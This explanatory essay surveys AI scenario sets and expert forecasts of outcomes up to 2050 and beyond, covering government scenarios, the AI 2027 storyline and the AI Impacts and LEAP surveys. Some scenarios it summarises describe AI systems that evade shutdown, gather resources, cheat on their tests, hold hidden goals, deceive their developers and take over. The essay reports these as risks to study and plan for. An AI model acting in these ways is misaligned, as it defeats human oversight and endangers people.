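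Suppose the team decides that most office jobs cannot disappear if AI progress stalls. The other three drivers can each take any of three levels, so this rule removes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The team then decides that the strongest models cannot be free to download under an effective ban on releasing them. This rule also excludes 27 combinations, but the first rule already removed three of them, one for each level of public trust. Together, the two rules remove 27 + 27 − 3 = 51 combinations, which leaves 192.

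The overlap would be larger if the two forbidden pairs shared a setting. For example, if the team ruled out stalled progress with mass job losses, and also stalled progress with high public trust, nine combinations would contain both pairs, so the two rules would remove only 45 combinations in total.

Checking pairs of settings rather than full combinations saves more effort as the number of drivers grows. Ten drivers with three settings each give 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs. However, pairwise checks miss conflicts that arise only when three settings occur together, so careful teams also check some triplets.

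Ruling out a pair is often a judgement about plausibility, though the arithmetic can make it look like logic. Free downloads contradict an effective ban, but AI progress could stall in 2028 while companies spent years learning to replace staff with existing systems. A team that rules out this combination removes 27 futures based on a debatable view of how fast businesses adapt. 192 combinations are still far too many to write up, so the team has to make most of the cuts another way.

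### Choosing the drivers

Two recent sets show how teams do this. The UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, revising a set it made in 2023 and published in April 2025. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published its five scenarios in July 2025.

For the 2023 set, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five drivers: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. The revised set has a sixth driver, job losses, which is separate from adoption because a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs if AI mostly helps people with their work.

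The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidate drivers and kept nine, choosing those that could change major policy decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped factors that act mainly through others, such as a public backlash, which would matter by making a treaty more likely. It also dropped factors that mainly follow from others, such as job loss. The government team included job loss, because a department has to plan for unemployment whatever causes it.

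The nine drivers are yes-or-no questions, and some have strict definitions. Automated AI research counts as achieved if AI agents can speed up all of AI research and development at least threefold. A multilateral safety agreement needs at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to accept binding limits on the most powerful models. Guardrails against misuse count as adequate if they prevent AI-assisted attacks or manipulation that would kill more than a million people, cause over $100 billion in damage or shift an election result by more than 3%.

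A forecasting site could resolve most of these questions more easily than it could decide whether the world had become Futurama. But the questions are about conditions along the way, and none covers whether life has become better or worse.

### From combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its 2023 set of scenarios from five drivers, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. It tested the extremes against one another and eliminated combinations that were implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

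Nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 combinations, and the Centre for Future Generations lists four kinds that it discarded:

- AI research is not automated and nobody has found a reliable way to make advanced AI share its developers' goals. The Centre thought this problem, known as alignment, less pressing when AI is less capable.
- The United States and China are in an escalating AI race although AI research is not automated. The Centre considered this unrealistic.
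- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no multilateral agreement. The Centre assumed that these could not all be true while private companies lead the field.
- Powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre left this out to keep the set manageable and "not because it is unlikely".

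These exclusions would leave 210 combinations (5 × 7 × 3 × 2). Five of the eight combinations of the drivers for automated research, alignment and the US–China race would remain. So would seven of the eight for the two drivers about who is ahead and the one about an agreement, and three of the four for open models and guardrails. The last driver, whether AI agents are economically useful, can take either value.

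The exclusions seem to have served as guides more than rules. In The Plateau, one of the published scenarios, AI runs out of good training data and agents learn to cheat on their tests. Apparently, AI research is not automated and alignment is unsolved in this scenario, a combination that was supposed to be excluded. The formula for the exclusion about open models also contradicts the explanation beside it, because it specifies the opposite combination, with inadequate guardrails. Neither slip does much harm to a set meant to start discussions, but a forecaster could not use this procedure to decide which futures are impossible.

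The Centre for Future Generations reduced the remaining combinations to about ten typical futures by grouping those that raised similar policy questions. A change in one driver did not get its own scenario if it made little difference to the decisions a government would face. Twenty outside experts, none with a direct industry affiliation, then commented on drafts. Some objected that an arms race could settle into a long standoff instead of leading to open conflict, so the Arms Race scenario now has both endings.

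The final five scenarios are The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. In Big AI, a few American companies control the most advanced systems. It ends either with digital workers driving growth at the expense of labour, or with firms so powerful that governments cannot challenge them. In Take-off, AI systems improve themselves. The computing power used in the largest training run is assumed to grow 2.5-fold a year at first in The Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and this growth later slows in all five scenarios.

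To help readers compare their five scenarios, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, place them on a chart with one axis for the speed of progress and another for how concentrated development is. They began with 25 possible drivers, but the chart shows only two, and they describe the scenarios' positions on it as approximate.

Similarities between published sets are not independent confirmation, because people who comment on one another's drafts tend to consider the same futures. The Centre for Future Generations cites the first British set as support for its method. Its outside contributors included Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who wrote a well-known storyline, and Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later wrote scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

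### What the British revision changed

In the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each driver. A high score is not always good, since 5 on job displacement means AI mainly replaces workers. The entries marked "about" come from a chart.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
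| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | about 4 | about 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score. AI progress slows after 2028 in both, and people remain better at most cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, legal and social limits restrict what AI may do, and defences against cyberattacks mostly keep up. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best commercial ones. This helps start-ups and makes middle powers less dependent on the United States, but it also helps criminals. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

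Like Futurama and AI-Dystopia, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe very different societies with the same level of technology. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most work, many new jobs appear, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply AI to most users, only half of the British workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels.

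Take-Off has no such counterpart. In this scenario, automated research from 2029 produces AI that outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task. These systems have hidden goals acquired in training and already control critical infrastructure. None of the five scenarios combines the highest capability with good security, so the set contains nothing like Singularia. The Government Office for Science argues that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, especially when progress is fast. That is a reason to think a safe take-off is less likely, but its omission from the five scenarios doesn't show that it is impossible.

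In the old set, Take-Off's predecessor, AI on a Knife Edge, was somewhat closer to the missing scenario, with a safety score of 4. The revision lowered that score to 1. It also merged the scenario with Unpredictable Advanced AI because the two overlapped. The Government Office for Science filled the freed place with Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

Other changes corrected the logic of individual scenarios. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because AI cannot displace workers on a large scale unless most firms use it. AI Wild West became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because its authors no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. Even the minimum capability score now means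 systems substantially better than those of 2026.

The scores are best read as rough labels, because Slow Burn has a 2 for access in the comparison of the two sets but a 3 in the scenario itself.

The Government Office for Science deliberately doesn't estimate probabilities for the scenarios in this table. It also assumes that the British government does nothing new in response to AI, so that officials can test a policy by adding it to each scenario. Unlike the scenarios, the actual future will include whatever the government decides to do.

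### Why official sets stop near 2030

The OECD's scenarios also end in 2030 and vary only one main driver, how far the abilities of the best systems will advance. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built the scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* from published evidence, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
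|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and a lot of human help |
| Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress Continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress Accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, with AI pursuing and revising broad goals |

Since AI may improve unevenly, Hobbs and colleagues also score nine kinds of ability, from language to robotics, and describe two variants of each scenario. In Progress Continues, for example, one variant has AI with poor memory and the other has AI that works only in digital environments. These variants matter for policy because systems with the same average score could threaten different jobs.

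The experts consulted could not rule out any of the four scenarios, which range from AI in 2030 being about as capable as in 2025 to AI broadly surpassing people. That range is already so wide that looking twenty years further ahead would do little to narrow what a government has to prepare for. The British set has a higher minimum level of capability, partly because its scenarios are set at a later date.

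Much of the evidence also extends only to about 2030. The Centre for Future Generations took its upper limit on training runs from a projection by the research group Epoch AI of what power supplies, chip factories and data would allow by that year. For later years, scenario writers have to guess whether the trends will continue and whether they will still matter.

Scenario sets also become outdated quickly. The Government Office for Science rewrote all its scenarios fourteen months after first publishing them, and the Centre for Future Generations found that one or two months of news could substantially change its projections. A nearby date probably also suits ministers, who can still act on most of what happens before then.

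The British scenarios do briefly cover developments towards 2040, with a warning that uncertainty grows considerably. Several of the outcome classes that people forecast for 2050 are still possible after any of these 2030 scenarios. After Slow Burn, AI could have a modest effect like that of computers in the 1990s, or a new design could bring sudden breakthroughs that institutions are not ready for. Transformation Economy could lead to a new social contract or a lasting division between rich owners and badly paid workers.

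### Sets that reach 2050

*Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2019), from the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, is one of the few sets of scenarios that go as far as 2050. It contains three scenarios of about ten pages each. The subtitles describe "It's Complicated" as a mixed bag, "Political/Economic Turmoil" as future despair and "If Humans Were Free" as a self-actualization economy, so the set ranges from bad to good with a mixed case in between.

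Several hundred futurists and other experts reviewed the drafts. The Millennium Project then held some 30 workshops in different countries, where people from government, business, education, the arts and science discussed what their own country should do. It condensed hundreds of suggestions into 93 actions and asked international panels to judge how feasible and effective each one was. The three futures therefore matter mainly as prompts for this list of policies to consider. They were written before ChatGPT, so they do not reflect the progress that shaped the sets for 2030.

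*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025) extends a chart of US output per person since 1870 to 2050 along several paths. In the central case, AI raises annual growth in output per person to 2.1% for ten years, according to the columnist John Thornhill in *Who's right about AI*. Output per person would then be about 23% higher at the end of the decade than at the start. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* gives the boost from AI as 0.3%. If that means percentage points, output per person after ten years would be about 3% higher than without AI.

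The other paths show what might happen if machine intelligence surpassed human intelligence and kept improving. On one, output rises almost vertically, and on another it falls to zero because humanity is extinct.

Wynne and Derr thus cover almost the entire spectrum, including its worst class, which government scenarios seldom show as a completed outcome. But a line on a chart doesn't show what drives the economy or how it gets from one year to the next. It also measures only output, so the lines for Singularia and AI-Dystopia might look the same. Average income could rise sharply in both, even though a tiny elite owns the machines in AI-Dystopia.

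### One year after another

To explain how such an outcome could come about, a writer has to put events in order. For "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022 that seemed realistic to him, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. The Centre for Future Generations drew on his treatment of computing power and competition between organisations when it chose what to track in its own scenarios.

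A storyline can show how a condition changes, while a grid usually shows only whether it holds. Özcan and colleagues tell Decentralised Mayhem, one ending of The Plateau, in dated steps. In late 2027, a company called OmniAI releases a powerful model for anyone to download. To limit misuse, it withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds safeguards that are hard to remove. Volunteers soon build their own agent software, but the safeguards hold until that December, when a research group breaks them without making the model worse. Unrestricted copies spread, and hackers scale up their attacks. Governments then ban the open release of large models, but this one can no longer be recalled.

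In the think tank's list of drivers, guardrails against misuse are either adequate or inadequate. In Decentralised Mayhem, they are adequate for a few weeks, and these weeks matter most. Governments resist calls for regulation because open models have become crucial to public services. A reader can identify the last moment when a ban would have helped, what officials believed at the time and who benefited from waiting, none of which appears in a table of settings.

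Writing a scenario's events in order exposes gaps. "AI takes control" can be an entry in a grid, but whoever writes a storyline has to explain which systems people handed over, why nobody objected and what the military did. If there is no convincing explanation, that counts against the scenario. Because a storyline has dates, readers can also watch for its early steps. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that planners decide beforehand which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own.

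A single storyline covers only one path. Each extra event makes the exact sequence less likely, even though it makes the story easier to imagine. Readers may also struggle to tell which details matter to the argument and which only make the story more vivid.

*AI 2027*, the best-known storyline about AI, appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and others for his organisation, the AI Futures Project. They worked forward from the present, as he had done in 2021, and revised the result using role-playing exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. At the time, they thought AI as capable as people was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

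In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research, and each generation of systems helps build the next. China steals one of the models, and the race between the two countries intensifies. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their latest system is working against them. The news leaks, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to continue.

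The story splits at this decision. In the "race" ending, the committee continues, the AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and people give AI more and more control of the economy and the armed forces. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside researchers and goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read. They build a superintelligence that obeys its overseers, and the world becomes enormously rich, but a small group holds extraordinary power.

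The catastrophic ending of *AI 2027* was finished first, and the hopeful one was added to show how things could also go better from much the same starting point. The endings of *The Plateau* differ because a company gambles on an enormous training run, which disappoints in one version and succeeds in the other. No committee could choose between those endings, since they depend on an unknown fact about the technology. *AI 2027* suggests that a decision can still change the outcome at a late stage. This would be important if true, but the story assumes it and cannot prove it.

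*AI Pathways*, published in 2025 by the non-profit Foresight Institute, describes two futures to 2035 as alternatives to scenarios of an AI race. In the Tool AI pathway, people build very capable systems but avoid giving them much autonomy. The d/acc pathway is named after a proposal to speed up defensive and decentralised technologies so that no single company or government controls AI. For both, the organisers chose a direction they found attractive and then asked how the world might get there. Because the pathways are goals as well as scenarios, the absence of a catastrophe in them is not a forecast that none will happen.

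### What a grade on the pace can show

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what happened. It concluded that progress on quantitative measures had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, but that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

If that pace continued, an event the story places a year ahead would be about eighteen months away. The committee's decision, which the story places thirty months after publication, would come after about forty-six, in early 2029 instead of autumn 2027. This conversion is rough because most of the acceleration in the story comes from AI doing AI research. A modest delay could grow if that feedback turned out weak, or shrink if it was strong.

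The AI Futures Project was grading its own work, and it is easy to be generous when judging whether a general description fits. However, it found that progress was slower than predicted, which was not the most flattering result possible. The exercise also shows that storylines can be graded sooner than most outcome classes. Nine months would have been too short to grade a probability assigned to Paperclipalypse, for example.

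The grade has no direct bearing on which ending is more likely, because both endings follow the same events up to autumn 2027. Suppose a reader gives the shared part of the story a 9% chance of being roughly right and, if it is, thinks extinction twice as likely as the hopeful ending. Extinction then has a 6% chance and the hopeful ending 3%. If the predictions for 2025 were good, the reader might double the 9% to 18%. The chances would rise to 12% and 6%, but extinction would still be twice as likely.

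Slower progress could change this ratio indirectly. It would give researchers more time to learn how to detect hidden goals and governments more time to pass laws. But it would also give competitors more time to catch up with the leading company, which could make it harder for anyone to stop. Whether delay helps on balance depends on which effects are stronger, and a measurement of how fast AI improved in 2025 is not enough to determine that.

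Only observations about the point where the endings divide could distinguish them. One is whether developers can tell that a system is deceiving them. Another is what a company does when it finds evidence of deception while a rival is only a few months behind.

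## What do expert panels expect, from the best outcome to the worst?

Most foresight teams decline to say how likely their scenarios are, but survey researchers ask experts for probabilities. Many of the figures people now quote come from two series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers how good or bad advanced AI will be for humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asks a standing panel about outcomes that can later be measured, such as deaths, growth rates and money lost to crime.

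### Five steps from good to bad

AI Impacts' scale goes back to a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked people at AI conferences and some of the field's most cited authors to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would one day exist, and to divide 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave the two bad effects a combined probability of about one in three. Müller and Bostrom set a lower bar for HLMI than later surveys did. Machines had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, whereas AI Impacts requires them to outdo people at every task.

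AI Impacts adopted the scale for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, it ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and kept the questions almost the same so that the answers could be compared. Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and give a probability to each of five steps describing its overall impact on humanity "in the long run". The steps are "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad", and "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

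Unlike the five worlds on Metaculus, this scale has a middle step for futures that change life beyond recognition in both good and bad ways. But only the two end steps have examples, so each respondent must decide where "on balance bad" ends and "extremely bad" begins.

Respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist, so every answer is a conditional forecast. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance that the outcome is "extremely bad" if it does. That researcher sees a 7% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The total risk from AI could be higher, because weaker systems can also do great harm. AI-Dystopia, for instance, requires only cheap surveillance and machines that follow orders.

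Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's framing, including that some questions ask respondents to assume HLMI will exist. The questions state this assumption openly, and even a researcher who doubts that HLMI is possible can say what it would do. The criticism applies more to how people quote the results than to the questions themselves, because readers are misled only when a headline omits the assumption.

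The lack of a date causes more trouble for anyone interested in 2050. If a respondent whose forecast for HLMI matches the 2023 median of 2047 gives 5% to "extremely bad", much of that 5% probably belongs to the years after 2050, but the answer doesn't show how much.

### The answers from 2023

AI Impacts ran its largest survey round so far in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome and a mean of 9%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

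About 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. While 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, meaning something as bad as extinction. Multiplying the two shares suggests that this group made up about a third of all respondents. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good" outcomes.

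The same respondent can easily hold these views together. Suppose she puts 15% on "extremely good", 45% on "on balance good", 20% on "more or less neutral", 15% on "on balance bad" and 5% on "extremely bad". A reporter could accurately call her an optimist, because she gives good outcomes three times the probability of bad ones, or write that she sees a 5% chance of an outcome like human extinction.

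### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% answered. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 responses.

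The numbers that reached the press come from a more direct question, which the 2023 survey also included, about the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. These figures aren't comparable with the 5% and 9% from the five-step scale, because the direct question doesn't require respondents to assume HLMI and it covers disempowerment as well as extinction. The difference therefore doesn't show that researchers' fears doubled in fourteen months. The direct question had already drawn higher answers than the scale in 2023.

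The 1,321 people who answered the same direct question in 2023 are the right comparison group. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their mean was 16.2% and their median was 5%. The mean therefore rose by about two percentage points, while the median doubled to 10%.

The median's jump from 5% to 10% makes the change in answers look larger than it was. People favor round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%. The median therefore stays at 5% until half the answers are 10% or higher, then jumps to 10%. When AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question in the 2024 round, 51% were 10% or higher, so a small change in who replied could have put the median back below 10%. The high estimates are harder to dismiss, since 26% of the pooled answers gave a chance of at least 25%.

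Researchers also moved the year by which they see a 50% chance of HLMI from 2047 to 2042, and the equivalent year for the automation of all occupations from 2116 to 2098. AI Impacts says it does not know why the two new dates are 56 years apart, although differences in definition and wording may explain some of the gap.

Two weaknesses in the sample could affect the figures on catastrophe. Nine out of ten people contacted did not reply, and those who worry most about AI, or who find such worries most annoying, may have been more willing to take part. The sample also probably includes too few people from the companies building the strongest models, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

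Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some of whom gave high estimates of the risk from AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews don't show how common these views are among insiders.

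Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also disagreed widely. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the direct question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. He put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers were far closer together, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is weak support for the human figure, because the models' training data probably included the earlier surveys. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to experts, forecasters, polls or similar sources.

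### Probabilities, opinions and priorities

Some polls produce similar numbers with a different meaning. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers what long-term effect they expected AI to have on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one.

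The 9.7% is close to the 9% that AI Impacts found for "extremely bad" in 2023, but it is the share of respondents who expect that outcome, whereas the 9% is the average probability respondents gave it. If every researcher gave extinction a 20% chance and a good outcome 80%, a poll like this would find that nobody expected an extremely negative effect.

A respondent can also give a catastrophe such as extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about problems they think almost certain. AI Impacts asked in 2024 how concerning various developments would be over the next thirty years. Misinformation such as deepfakes worried 83% of respondents substantially or extremely, large-scale manipulation of public opinion worried 77%, and powerful AI with badly chosen goals worried 46%. Portfolio also mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as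 their chief concern when answering in their own words.

In the 2024 round, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but they disagreed about the pace of development. When AI Impacts asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

Experts also seem to disagree when the question includes a deadline. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and another group refused to give a figure because too little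 is known.

### LEAP and its two worlds

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) mostly describes outcomes with numerical thresholds instead of adjectives. About once a month, it surveys AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The threshold for an "extremely bad" outcome is the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, while a good outcome is defined by a certain number of malaria deaths or a certain rate of economic growth.

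For many of these questions, LEAP also collects separate forecasts that assume different levels of AI progress by 2030. In the *slow progress* scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the *rapid progress* scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Rapid progress would bring something like HLMI about twelve years before the median date in AI Impacts' latest survey.

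The assumption about the speed of AI progress covers only the years to 2030. AI could still surpass people in 2038 after a slow start, and a panellist who forecasts deaths in 2050 has to allow for that. Slow progress therefore differs from AI-Fizzle. The difference between the two columns of a LEAP forecast for 2050 reflects how much a fast start matters, and it would probably be larger if progress in the slow scenario had to stay slow after 2030.

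LEAP's panellists expect the capabilities in the rapid scenario to arrive later than it assumes. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outdo a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

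Multiplying these medians gives a rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The product of two medians need not match anyone's view, but it suggests that many panellists would be surprised to see the rapid scenario by 2030. They may be too cautious. Their median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR, which runs the benchmark used for this forecast, had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

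### How big, without saying how good

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts to rate the impact AI will have by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is for something as momentous as the rise of humans.

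| Group | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Level 7 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 34.5% |

These are average probabilities, and the last column is the remainder up to 100%. On average, experts therefore give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040.

Silver's scale measures how large a change is, but not whether it is for better or worse. Futurama and AI-Dystopia share the same technology, so they should get about the same score. Singularia and Paperclipalypse should both be at level 10, since the AI in them resembles a new species. The 11% that experts give to level 10 would therefore have to cover both the best and the worst of the five worlds.

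The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, so it could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Among participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

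People who expect AI to have a larger impact have reason to give more probability to both the best and the worst outcomes. How they divide it between the two depends on whether they expect the impact to be good. In a separate LEAP question that used verbal ratings, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42.0% of the public.

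Even experts who are optimistic about AI don't expect it to improve everything. Nearly three-quarters of experts think AI will make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% think it will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Among the public, 66.7% share that last view, although the public differs from the experts on most of the other questions.

### Gains and dangers in the same world

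The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about risks, and the tenth, in June and July, about benefits. Both used the slow and rapid scenarios. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

| What LEAP asked about | After slow progress | After rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
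| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

In the rapid world, people have much less disease, live longer and face five times the risk of a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions. A forecaster who accepts every forecast in the right-hand column is both more hopeful and more alarmed than one who expects AI to remain an assistant, so neither "optimist" nor "pessimist" fully describes their view.

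The gains and dangers are hard to weigh against each other, but a rough calculation gives a sense of their size. With about eight billion people alive, a catastrophe above LEAP's threshold would kill at least 800 million. Raising its chance from 1% to 5% adds 32 million deaths on average. The scenarios differ by 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases in 2050. If that gap grows steadily from zero in 2026, rapid progress saves about 14 million lives by 2050.

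On these figures alone, the added risk outweighs the gain. But the calculation counts only three diseases, and panellists probably expect progress against many others, since they forecast ten extra years of life expectancy. It also uses medians in place of averages, which probably understates the risk, because a few very high estimates would raise an average but not a median. The result also depends on whether a person thinks the end of a civilisation is worse than the deaths alone.

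The difference between 1% and 5% also can't be taken as the amount of risk that a government could remove by slowing AI down, because part of it may have other causes. A world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulators or companies that race harder, for example. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the comparison partially identifies the effect of rapid progress.

### What LEAP counts as a catastrophe

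The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Investigators could use census data to check whether this threshold was met, but they might argue for years about whether AI was the cause.

The threshold differs from the worst class in every scheme described so far. It includes disasters from which civilisation recovers, which Bostrom would not count as existential, but excludes a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, which he might well count.

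This makes LEAP's results hard to compare with the 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey. LEAP's median expert gives only a 1% or 5% chance by 2050, even though its question counts death tolls short of extinction. Part of the difference must come from the deadline, because AI Impacts sets none. Some of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed may also have been thinking mostly of disempowerment, and the two organisations asked different people.

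Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel wrote that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to alarm governments into adopting protective rules first. The median expert thinks it as likely as not that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

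LEAP also asked experts about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related one. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow.

Experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to protect the world much from pandemics or nuclear war, even with machines better than any human scientist. After rapid progress, the total risk is 15% and AI accounts for about 10 points of it, which leaves roughly 5 for other causes. After slow progress, the AI-related risk of 2% is about 30% of the total, so the total is near 7% and other causes again account for about 5 points. These estimates are inferred from medians and could be wrong by a point or two.

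### Smaller disasters

The median expert gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause a major harm event, meaning one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters say 70% and the public 35%. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters see a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. They most often expect it to start with an AI error in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack.

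These percentages sound far more alarming than 1% or 5%, but they refer to an event that can be far smaller. If AI caused one railway accident that killed 50 people and otherwise served everybody well, the outcome would still count as Futurama. The 62% is therefore weak evidence of which end of the spectrum experts expect.

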